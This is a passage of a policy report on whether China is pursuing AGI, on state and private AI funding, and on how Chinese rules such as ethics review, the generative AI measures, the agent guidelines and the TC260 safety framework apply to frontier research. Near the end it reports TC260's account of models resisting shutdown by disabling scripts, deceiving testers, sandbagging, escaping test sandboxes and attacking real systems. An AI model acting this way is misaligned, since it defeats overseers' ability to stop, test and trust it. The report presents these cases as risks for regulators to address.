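Chinese scientists were evidently doing this kind of research before the State Council's AI plan asked for it, which also weakens the link to policy. CSET had earlier studied 352 Chinese papers on similar topics and considered the results consistent with the new ones. The average date of those papers was 2016, a year before the State Council published the plan.

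CSET's analysts also acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection, and that the collection may miss part of the effort because governments do not publish their most sensitive research. The study concentrated on attempts to imitate human thinking and gave little attention to large language models, which have since become the leading companies' main hope for building AGI.

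Budgets would be better evidence of what the state wants, but they are hard to find. William Hannas, the study's lead author, has collected Chinese government funding plans for 2024 and 2025. He told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly what China spends, and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of government spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large language models. He based this on the number of funding items he had seen, so a small grant may count as much as a large one.

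### The institutes

Two publicly backed institutes in Beijing come up repeatedly in this debate. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the more explicit about its aim, which the Jamestown Foundation describes as building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities, and in October 2022 it became the host of China's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. A year earlier, the city had announced a General AI Innovation Park nearby, due for completion in 2024.

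The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) uses methods closer to those of the companies. RAND lists it as the public-sector developer of a large model called WuDao. In 2023, CSET described Huang Tiejun, then the academy's leader, as a strong advocate of artificial superintelligence. The US government has since added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

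BIGAI is the best evidence for Johnson's view. A government with no interest in AGI would hardly have given national status to a laboratory led by Song-Chun Zhu, because of what he means by general AI. But a state can support an ambitious institute without making its aim a national goal, as governments do with fusion power. Johnson gives no budget for BIGAI, which wrote only 39 of the 850 papers in CSET's set, ranking ninth among Chinese institutions. BIGAI has a distinctive theory of intelligence, and there is no sign that it trains models on the scale of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's.

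### The money

Spending figures in this debate are hard to compare because they cover different periods and purposes. The main source for private investment is Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field. It puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at more than 23 times the Chinese figure. According to the report, this comparison understates total Chinese spending, because "guidance funds", through which the Chinese state invests in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. For 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds up the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

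| Who pays | Amount | Period | For what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidance funds | $184 billion (estimate) | 2000–2023 | Stakes in AI firms | Stanford HAI |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | Five years from 2025 | Chips, data, algorithms, robots, new materials and more | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese state AI fund | $8.2 billion | Not given | AI start-ups | RAND |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) | Three years from 2025 | Cloud and AI hardware | ChinaTalk |
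| Private investors in China | $12.4 billion | 2025 | AI companies | Stanford HAI |
| Private investors in the US | $285.9 billion | 2025 | AI companies | Stanford HAI |
| Four large US companies | $650 billion | 2026 | AI, largely data centres | Brookings |
| US government | $20.4 billion | 2013–2024 | AI contracts and grants | Stanford HAI |

The Chinese state has clearly invested more in AI than the American government has. Its guidance funds averaged nearly $8 billion a year, compared with less than $2 billion a year in American contracts and grants, although taking a stake in a company differs from funding a research contract. American private investment exceeds both. The guidance funds' total over 24 years is about two-thirds of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

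Large companies' own spending shows a similar gap. Alibaba plans to spend an average of about $17.5 billion a year. The four American companies plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much. Tom's Hardware later put their combined plans at about $725 billion. There is no comparable total for Chinese companies in 2026.

Chinese public spending has grown since the period covered by Stanford's estimate. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, according to the Greek news site Enikos, that the Chinese government and state banks had promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025. The Bank of China's programme is presumably part of that. A technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026 offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* cites a Bloomberg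 report that the government may also give chipmakers up to 500 billion yuan in new subsidies.

It is unclear how much of this would help to build AGI. Chips and data centres can be used to train frontier models, but they are just as useful for running chatbots and inspecting car parts. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that state banks prefer mature technologies to speculative research, and RAND found some of the public support wasteful, including the way officials allocate AI chips. A national programme to build AGI would probably need to spend much more selectively.

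### Is there a national project?

China's best-known national technology project, "two bombs, one satellite", produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. According to ChinaTalk, Xi praises such mobilisation in general terms but has not applied it to AGI. During his February visit to the technology park, he again praised the state's ability to concentrate resources on major projects.

The government announced an AI "megaproject" after the 2017 plan, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic puts its budget at just $300 million and says the money went to dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025, when American companies were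 building clusters of 100,000.

The Believer replies that China would have built clusters of that size if American export controls had not blocked it from getting the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them among many small data centres. If those estimates are right, China could have brought far more of its chips together if its government had been determined to reach AGI.

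More recent priorities have also been broad. In its recommendations for the current five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee listed the industries it expects to drive future growth, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). The list includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, but not AGI. ECNS also reports an official estimate that China's core AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. The State Council's 2017 target was 1 trillion by 2030, so China apparently met that target five years early without developing AGI.

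On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee and the State Council issued the newest national document, on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by technology and rising productivity. National Law Review's summary of its AI provisions, in *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, does not mention AGI. The article describes 19 tasks meant to guide policy until 2030, from basic research and patents to researchers' pay. Reuters reported that the document warns against blind investment. In the main passage on AI, the leadership calls for full implementation of AI Plus, more computing power and data, humanoid robots and other smart devices, and breakthroughs in basic theory. The leadership also wants systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

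The warning about investment seems to concern waste. Elsewhere in the document, the leadership tells officials to avoid "duplication and fragmentation" when building scientific facilities. Arcesati had already noted that local governments short of cash were rushing to join AI Plus. A provincial data centre might lose its funding as a result, but a laboratory with a promising model would be at little risk. According to Global Times' *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, the same guidelines encourage capable private companies to lead major national research tasks.

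A secret project remains possible, especially in the military, but it would be hard to hide completely because it would need many scarce chips and many researchers whom companies are competing to hire.

### What company leaders want

Many Chinese executives say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, said his company was working on superintelligence and wanted to lead the world. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent and is now its chief AI scientist, wants to create a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. Others are less convinced, including Robin Li of Baidu, who has said that the most powerful AI is still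 far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has made the most ambitious statements about AGI. In February 2025 he named it as the company's ultimate goal. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had changed the goal to superintelligence. Johnson quotes the later statement as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but Wu was speaking for Alibaba. In February he gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, saying that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

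Chan makes a distinction that Johnson misses. He told Congress that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI, while policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on several other races, such as making models more efficient. Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 suggests how the companies' aims and the government's interact. They reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, which later promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones. If Liang asked for help with AGI, the report did not reflect it.

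The separation is incomplete, because state money also reaches companies that pursue AGI. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, although its founder had openly declared his interest in superintelligence. The funds may have wanted a strong Chinese supplier of language models and cared little about his longer-term plans, but their money supports both.

An article published in The Wire China in September 2026 argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 surprised people who had taken Beijing's interest in economic growth as proof that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is close. The models are good evidence that Chinese laboratories want to do more than build applications, but they don't show that the state has adopted the laboratories' goal of building AGI.

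### Why research may be free without a race

A government that isn't racing to build AGI may still leave AGI research unrestricted. Advisers who think AGI is a long way off have little reason to draft rules for it. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that some engineers in leading Chinese laboratories also consider an existential threat remote, because they are still catching up with American models. Neither these engineers nor their regulators intend to slow down.

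Officials also want much of what a laboratory produces on the way to AGI. A model that reasons better is more useful in a hospital or factory, and it may also be a step towards AGI. The training work is the same whether the goal is practical use or AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. This gives them a reason to control how people use a model, but no obvious reason to make it less capable.

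A real race to build AGI might bring more restrictions on research. Governments tend to keep strategic weapons programmes secret and choose who works on them. A Chinese crash programme would probably make it harder for companies to publish their models' weights, as several of the best companies now do. Johnson himself expects that success would tie AGI to the Party's system of control.

Private companies can pursue AGI without a national project, as they do in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. In early 2025 it moved to dismiss most of the federal employees working on AI, and it later allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper warns that the Chinese government may still feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a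 race to superintelligence takes hold. That pressure could lead it to give its laboratories more money and watch them more closely.

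## Which Chinese rules apply to AGI research, and at what stage?

One binding Chinese rule applies to AI research before a model reaches the public. Since December 2023, laboratories whose AI work touches on sensitive ethical questions have had to submit it to an ethics committee, which can suspend or end a project. But the committee usually belongs to the laboratory, and the list of projects that also need outside experts' approval does not mention frontier models. The rules that cause the long waits Matt Sheehan describes apply only when a company offers a model to the public.

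None of these rules sets a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a training run brings extra duties. They also do not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Force | Applies before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology ethics review measures | In force since December 2023 | Binding | Yes |
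| AI ethics review measures | Issued in spring 2026, on trial | Binding in wording, with a pilot in some provinces | Yes |
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Binding | No, though they affect the choice of training data |
| Safety standard for generative AI services | Final | Voluntary in form | No, though it covers training data |
| Human-like interaction measures | In force since July 2026 | Binding | No |
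| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Law, but with tasks for the state only | No duty on laboratories |
| Opinions on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Policy guidance | In principle |
| Safety standard for AI agents | In drafting until about the end of 2027 | Will bind | Probably not |
| General AI law | Under study | None yet | Unknown |

### The research exemption

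The 2023 regulation on generative AI has an explicit exemption for research. The CAC and six other government bodies issued it as "interim measures", and it took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies the measures only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop and use the technology are exempt if they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".

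Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, concluded that the measures exclude both research and internal applications. It found that the final text gives immature services more leeway and puts more emphasis on encouraging innovation than the April 2023 draft did. Officials also removed fines and the termination of services from the article on violations, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These changes suggest that officials deliberately left room for research.

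A company that already runs a public chatbot, such as Alibaba, can probably develop the chatbot's successor outside the measures, even though the current chatbot falls under them. Article 2 begins by limiting the measures to public services, and a model that nobody outside the company can use isn't one. Read literally, the exemption covers only organisations that have never offered a public service, which would put Alibaba's next model under the measures from the first day of training. Han Kun's reading fits the opening of Article 2 better.

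### Training

The imaginary laboratory in Beijing begins by collecting data. China's laws on personal information, data security and intellectual property apply to it as they do to other companies. Article 7 of the generative AI measures more specifically requires the developer to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse.

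Article 7 covers "pre-training", the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data, but its duties fall on "providers", which Article 22 defines as those who offer a generative AI service. A laboratory that is only doing research is not a provider. It becomes one at launch, when it may be months too late to change the data. Under Article 19, inspectors can then ask where the data came from and how the algorithm works. A laboratory that plans a public chatbot therefore has good reason to choose its data carefully from the start, much more than one that will keep its model to itself.

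The final version of the national safety standard for generative AI services adds procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission, according to the translator's note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The note describes officials' ability to enforce the stricter parts as doubtful, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

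The laboratory's duties under Article 7 concern the content of the training data, so they would not change if it trained a model ten times as large on the same data.

### Ethics review

The ethics rules apply directly to research. The general version, translated in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), covers subjects from stem cells to algorithms. Article 4 requires an organisation working on AI to set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive ethical areas.

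In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued a version of the ethics review rules for AI alone. They adopted it on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments*, and announced it on 3 April. Article 2, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It has no exemption for work that stays inside a company.

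Before starting work, the Beijing laboratory would have to decide whether its project carries such risks. If it does, the project leader applies to the laboratory's committee. The application describes the aims, funding, algorithms, data and testing methods, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the 2023 measures, a committee has at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

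Committee members consider human welfare, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. On controllability, they ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation. Someone worried about AGI might ask the same questions, but the measures don't prescribe a test or define an unacceptable result. A committee could therefore examine controllability closely or accept a short written assurance.

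After approval, the committee reviews the project again, generally at least once a year. Under Article 17 of the AI measures, it may suspend or terminate the work if necessary. No other Chinese rule described here comes closer to a power to stop a training run midway. However, the laboratory sets up the committee and pays for it. The measures require the laboratory to let the committee work independently, but its members would often be colleagues of the people running the expensive training they might have to stop. A laboratory without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre instead.

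The articles refer back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only for sensitive research, so Geopolitechs overstates the rule when it says that every company developing AI must have one. Two members can handle a low-risk project under a simplified procedure. Geopolitechs also compares the system to the regulation of medicines, but the developer's own committee makes the final decision on an AI project, while a government agency approves a new medicine.

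### Which projects need outside experts?

Some projects need a second review by experts whom the authorities choose. The annex to the 2026 measures lists three kinds of development project:

- systems that integrate humans with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness;
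- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The 2023 annex already included the same three among its seven activities, and the other four concerned biology and medicine. The newer measures therefore added no category for powerful general-purpose models.

After the laboratory's committee has approved a listed project, the organisation applies for the second review. According to 中国电子报 (China Electronics News), central state-owned enterprises apply to the responsible ministry, and other companies apply to the local authorities. Under the 2023 measures, at least five experts examine the laboratory committee's opinion, and two-thirds of them must agree on the outcome. The laboratory's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion, and it generally checks an approved project every six months.

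Provincial officials would therefore organise the panel for a private company such as DeepSeek. The review could still be honest, but governments that subsidise AI companies have an obvious reason not to delay a promising local laboratory.

The list does not name frontier training, and nothing in the annex depends on a model's size or general ability. The entry on public opinion is the most likely to cover such training. A powerful language model can write persuasive propaganda, and the entry refers to developing such systems, so a committee could send the project to outside experts while the model is still in training. The laboratory might reply that a model without public users can't mobilise anyone, but the wording somewhat favours the committee because it refers to what a system can do, not who has access to it.

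The entry on autonomous decisions would fit an AI system that runs a power station. It fits a model that designs and trains its own successor less well, unless officials decided that AI research counts as a setting with safety risks. On the ordinary reading, a laboratory would need only its own committee's approval to work on recursive self-improvement.

Article 26 narrows the second review further. Outside experts may not be needed if a project already has to go through filing or approval under other rules, including those on generative AI, and that process covers ethical requirements. Most public chatbots could probably qualify for this exception. A model built only for use inside the company could not, because it would never go through filing. Read literally, the ethics rules are therefore stricter for an internal model that could sway public opinion than for a chatbot with millions of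 users. The drafters may not have intended this, and its practical effect depends on whether anyone considers an internal model capable of swaying the public.

### How binding is ethics review?

Both versions of the measures can reasonably be called binding, although official reports use softer language. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the AI version a "trial guideline", but the articles of that version say that organisations "shall" apply for review. The 2023 version lists punishable violations, such as working without approval, going beyond what a committee approved, and starting a listed project without both reviews.

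The penalties are vague. Neither version has its own scale of fines, and Article 32 of the AI measures instead refers officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A laboratory that lied about its data might break one of those laws, but the penalty is less clear for a laboratory whose only offence was to train a powerful model without asking its committee.

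The review system is also very new. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a pilot to work out how the reviews should operate. The pilot starts in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks that prompted the programme, and neither has much to do with a model escaping control.

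### Testing

Chinese developers can choose which tests to run on a trained model, but they have to describe their testing methods in an ethics application. The Governance Framework is guidance, so it does not change this legal position. No rule described here sets a level of dangerous capability at which developers would have to stop. If they found that the model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, they would have to report the change in ethical risks to the ethics committee, which would decide whether the work could continue.

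The 90 percent test that Sheehan describes applies only to public services. A laboratory might run it early to avoid trouble later, but it doesn't need the result to keep doing research.

### Internal use and AI agents

Next, the laboratory uses copies of the model as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to work on its successor. The generative AI measures do not cover this work, so the ethics committee's follow-up reviews are the main formal check.

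On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued joint opinions on the use and development of AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of the drive to implement AI Plus. Under the opinions, safety should be a bottom-line requirement throughout agents' development and use, and the Chinese text published by Sinocism explicitly includes research and development (技术研发). In principle, then, the opinions cover agents that a laboratory builds for itself.

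According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the three bodies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. They also want users to keep the final say over the agent's autonomous actions. In AI research, a laboratory might let an agent fix a bug alone but require a researcher's permission before it starts a large training run. The drafters don't apply the distinction to AI research, though, and they leave the boundaries for later work.

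In the translation, the opinions' passage on controlling agents is a policy goal. It calls for tools that would make it easier to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and sets no deadline or penalty. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, makes this sound like an obligation by saying that the opinions "require developers to improve" their ability to do these things. The translation also lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that research on agent security should help prevent.

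The opinions call for stronger measures in sensitive sectors and key industries. In those fields, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, tests and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions favor self-assessment and industry rules. They do not place frontier AI research in either group, but they call for better general-purpose foundation models and for agents that can help with scientific theory. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which fairly summarizes the opinions' priorities.

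A binding standard for AI agents may follow. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on a mandatory standard called "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" (国家标准委, 2026). The CAC is in charge and TC260 will organise the work. The three named drafting organisations are China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre, none of which is a frontier laboratory. They have 18 months, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027.

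The word "application" in the title suggests that the standard will cover agents in use. A broad definition of the term could include a laboratory's internal agents, but one limited to products and services would exclude the agents that build the next model.

In the meantime, TC260 issued advisory security guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Later that month it asked for comments on a draft standard for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) says the draft recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access control. Both documents could help a careful laboratory contain its agents, but neither gives officials grounds to stop the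 laboratory's research.

### Publication of weights

Suppose the laboratory now publishes the model's weights. The generative AI measures do not mention weights. Article 22 includes access through programmable interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model, so a laboratory cannot avoid the measures by selling access only to developers. But if others download the weights, the laboratory does not run the downloaded copies or see what users ask them. If another company uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China, that company is the provider and takes on the duties.

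The older rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated text, images and voices, may reach further. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules, they require algorithm filing both from services with influence over public opinion and from companies that give those services technical support. A laboratory that helps a customer run its model could fall under that duty. The case is much weaker for a laboratory that posts its model online and doesn't know who downloads it.

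Ethics review is another possible check on the publication of model weights. Article 9 of the 2023 measures requires applicants to tell the committee how they plan to announce their results, so a committee could object before the weights are published, while an objection is still useful. However, the measures do not require committees to object, or specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish.

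### Public service

The laboratory's most detailed legal duties apply when it opens the chatbot to the public. Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that millions of people can ask about news, history or politics clearly qualifies. The article contains no test questions, so companies rely on the national standard for the details.

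The duties continue after launch. Providers must label generated images and video, handle complaints and protect what users type. Under Article 14, if a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities. This is the closest the measures come to ordering a change to a model, and only output to the public triggers it.

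Under Article 21, officials punish violations through other laws where those apply. Where no other law applies, they can issue warnings, publicly criticise the company or order corrections. If the company refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. A suspension could be very expensive for a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue, but it would not prevent the company from training its next model in the meantime.

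Chatbots that act as companions face extra rules. Five agencies issued measures on human-like interaction services, and the measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and that users must see a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

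The law firm thinks these measures probably don't cover research or internal use, because they too apply to services for the public. The measures also exclude work assistants and scientific research services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Training has no comparable numerical thresholds, and these measure audience size, so a very capable model with few users could stay below them. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is negligible for a frontier laboratory. An order to close the service would be a much greater concern.

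### The Cybersecurity Law and a general AI law

All of these rules rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and since January 2026 the law has included an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting basic research and algorithm development, and to building up training data and computing power. The state must also improve ethical norms, monitor risks and strengthen safety supervision. A laboratory can't violate the article, because it gives duties only to the state. But it gives ministries a firmer basis for further rules, which could cover research.

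A general AI law would matter more, but China doesn't have one yet. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also covers computing power, data and algorithms, so lawmakers could conceivably use it to introduce a compute threshold. They could equally use it to increase the supply of computing power, which would fit the rest of Chinese policy better. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation, so a law still seems some way off.

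Chinese scholars have proposed stricter controls on research. In 2023 a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law with a "negative list" of high-risk AI. Developers would need a government permit to work on anything on the list, even if they did not plan to offer it to the public. The scholars left the contents of the list to a future regulator, so it might include frontier models or only a few narrow uses. The proposal has no legal force. If lawmakers adopted it and the regulator listed frontier models, the Beijing laboratory would need a permit before training one.

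## What does Beijing say about losing control of AI, and would it slow research?

Chinese officials say that AI could escape human control, and their warnings have grown stronger each year since 2024. In September 2026 TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, wrote that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. But neither the committee nor any leader who has spoken about the danger is known to have proposed pausing, capping or slowing research. They want better monitoring, more standards and faster lawmaking. When the heads of American laboratories called for a slowdown the same month, Chinese state newspapers replied that the real purpose was to hold China back.

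### Three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It wrote the first to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build agreement among governments, companies and research institutes, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee publishes the text in both Chinese and English. The CAC said the second version would help international cooperation on AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The intended audience therefore includes foreign governments, which is one reason not to treat every sentence as an instruction to Chinese laboratories.

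The drafters have changed their account of loss of control each time.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New in the account of how AI might escape control | AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | AI improves itself recursively, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control |
| When | In a future that nobody can rule out | In the future | Early signs already visible |
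| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with runaway agents as a prominent risk |
| Risk grading | Grades for AI systems, as a concept only | Five levels of risk, based on three criteria | The same three criteria, with an appendix on grading |

The 2024 and 2025 passages that The Straits Times compares concern a future danger. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the 2025 changes to the framework a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). He listed national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the things to protect. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern in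 the 2025 version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, who may influence Party leaders but do not decide for them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a tendency to accelerate itself, with models learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves. It adds that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human prediction and control. TC260 evidently thinks that recursive self-improvement has begun, at least as a tendency, though it does not claim that any model improves itself without human help.

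The drafters' list of defects in models includes breaking rules to finish a task, acquiring system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. In their examples, some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Others escaped an isolated test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

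TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name a model or claim to have tested one itself. It concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests are a problem for any government that relies on testing before launch, as China's does, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

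### Innovation as the first priority

The same drafters want research to continue. In their opening statement of principles, they call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, a few words later, call preventing AI risks their "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点), so an official could quote the statement in support of either. In the first numbered principle, which is more practical, they ask for a tolerant attitude (包容态度) to research and applications, regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can try new technology under supervision, and room for companies to make mistakes and correct them.

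That principle also calls for prompt measures against risks to the public's rights, national security and "human survival and development". On paper, this would justify stopping a dangerous research project, but the principle sets no level of risk at which the authorities must act and specifies no particular measure. Elsewhere the document describes good governance as "running alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology, which suggests a regulator who keeps up with the laboratories without trying to hold them back.

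TC260 wants to "actively study" rules on catastrophic risk that everyone could agree on, which is a weak commitment. The clause still matters for AGI research because such rules would probably have to address what a model can do, which China's chatbot rules mostly do not. TC260 may have an international agreement in mind, since it also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for global rules.

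Section 5.1 of the framework contains safety guidelines for researching and developing models and algorithms. It takes up about two pages of the Chinese text, compared with about nine for an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the first version, TC260 wrote separate guidelines for different kinds of participant. In the second, it organized them by stage in a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Research now has its own stage, so a laboratory in Beijing can consult official safety advice before it trains a model.

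In Appendix 1, TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The levels in the 2025 version ran from low to "extremely serious". A regulator can learn little from the first two criteria about a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used, but an official who wanted to restrict the training of frontier models could start from the intelligence criterion. So far TC260 does not seem to be moving towards such restrictions, since the national grading standard that SESEC mentions is for AI applications.

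Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they manage the risks of AI products and oversee companies' business (excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). A laboratory with a chatbot to launch would therefore be unwise to ignore the framework, though one that is only training a model has less reason to follow it.

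### What leaders and Party journals have said

Xi Jinping's statements carry the most authority. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to risks within the technology and risks that follow from it. Officials soon repeated his words. A week later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, listed four questions he had asked about AI, including how people should live with machines that begin to think. In its preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that it drew up the document to look for answers to the same questions. Both texts share a passage about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, presumably taken from Xi.

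In practice, Xi's demand is a goal, although read literally it would forbid anyone to build an AI that people could not control. He is not known to have said how to check whether a model meets it or what should happen to a laboratory whose model fails. The four recommendations in his speech also put openness and innovation first and risk second. Mint reports that after his remark on human control he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a veiled criticism of American restrictions on chips.

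Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific on 1 September. Channel NewsAsia reported that Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape isolated test environments, evade safety limits and attack real systems. Wang has far less power than Xi but works for the agency that would probably write any binding rule. TC260 described the same behaviour two weeks later, so Wang was probably expressing the regulator's view. Still, the call for vigilance does not require laboratories to do anything new.

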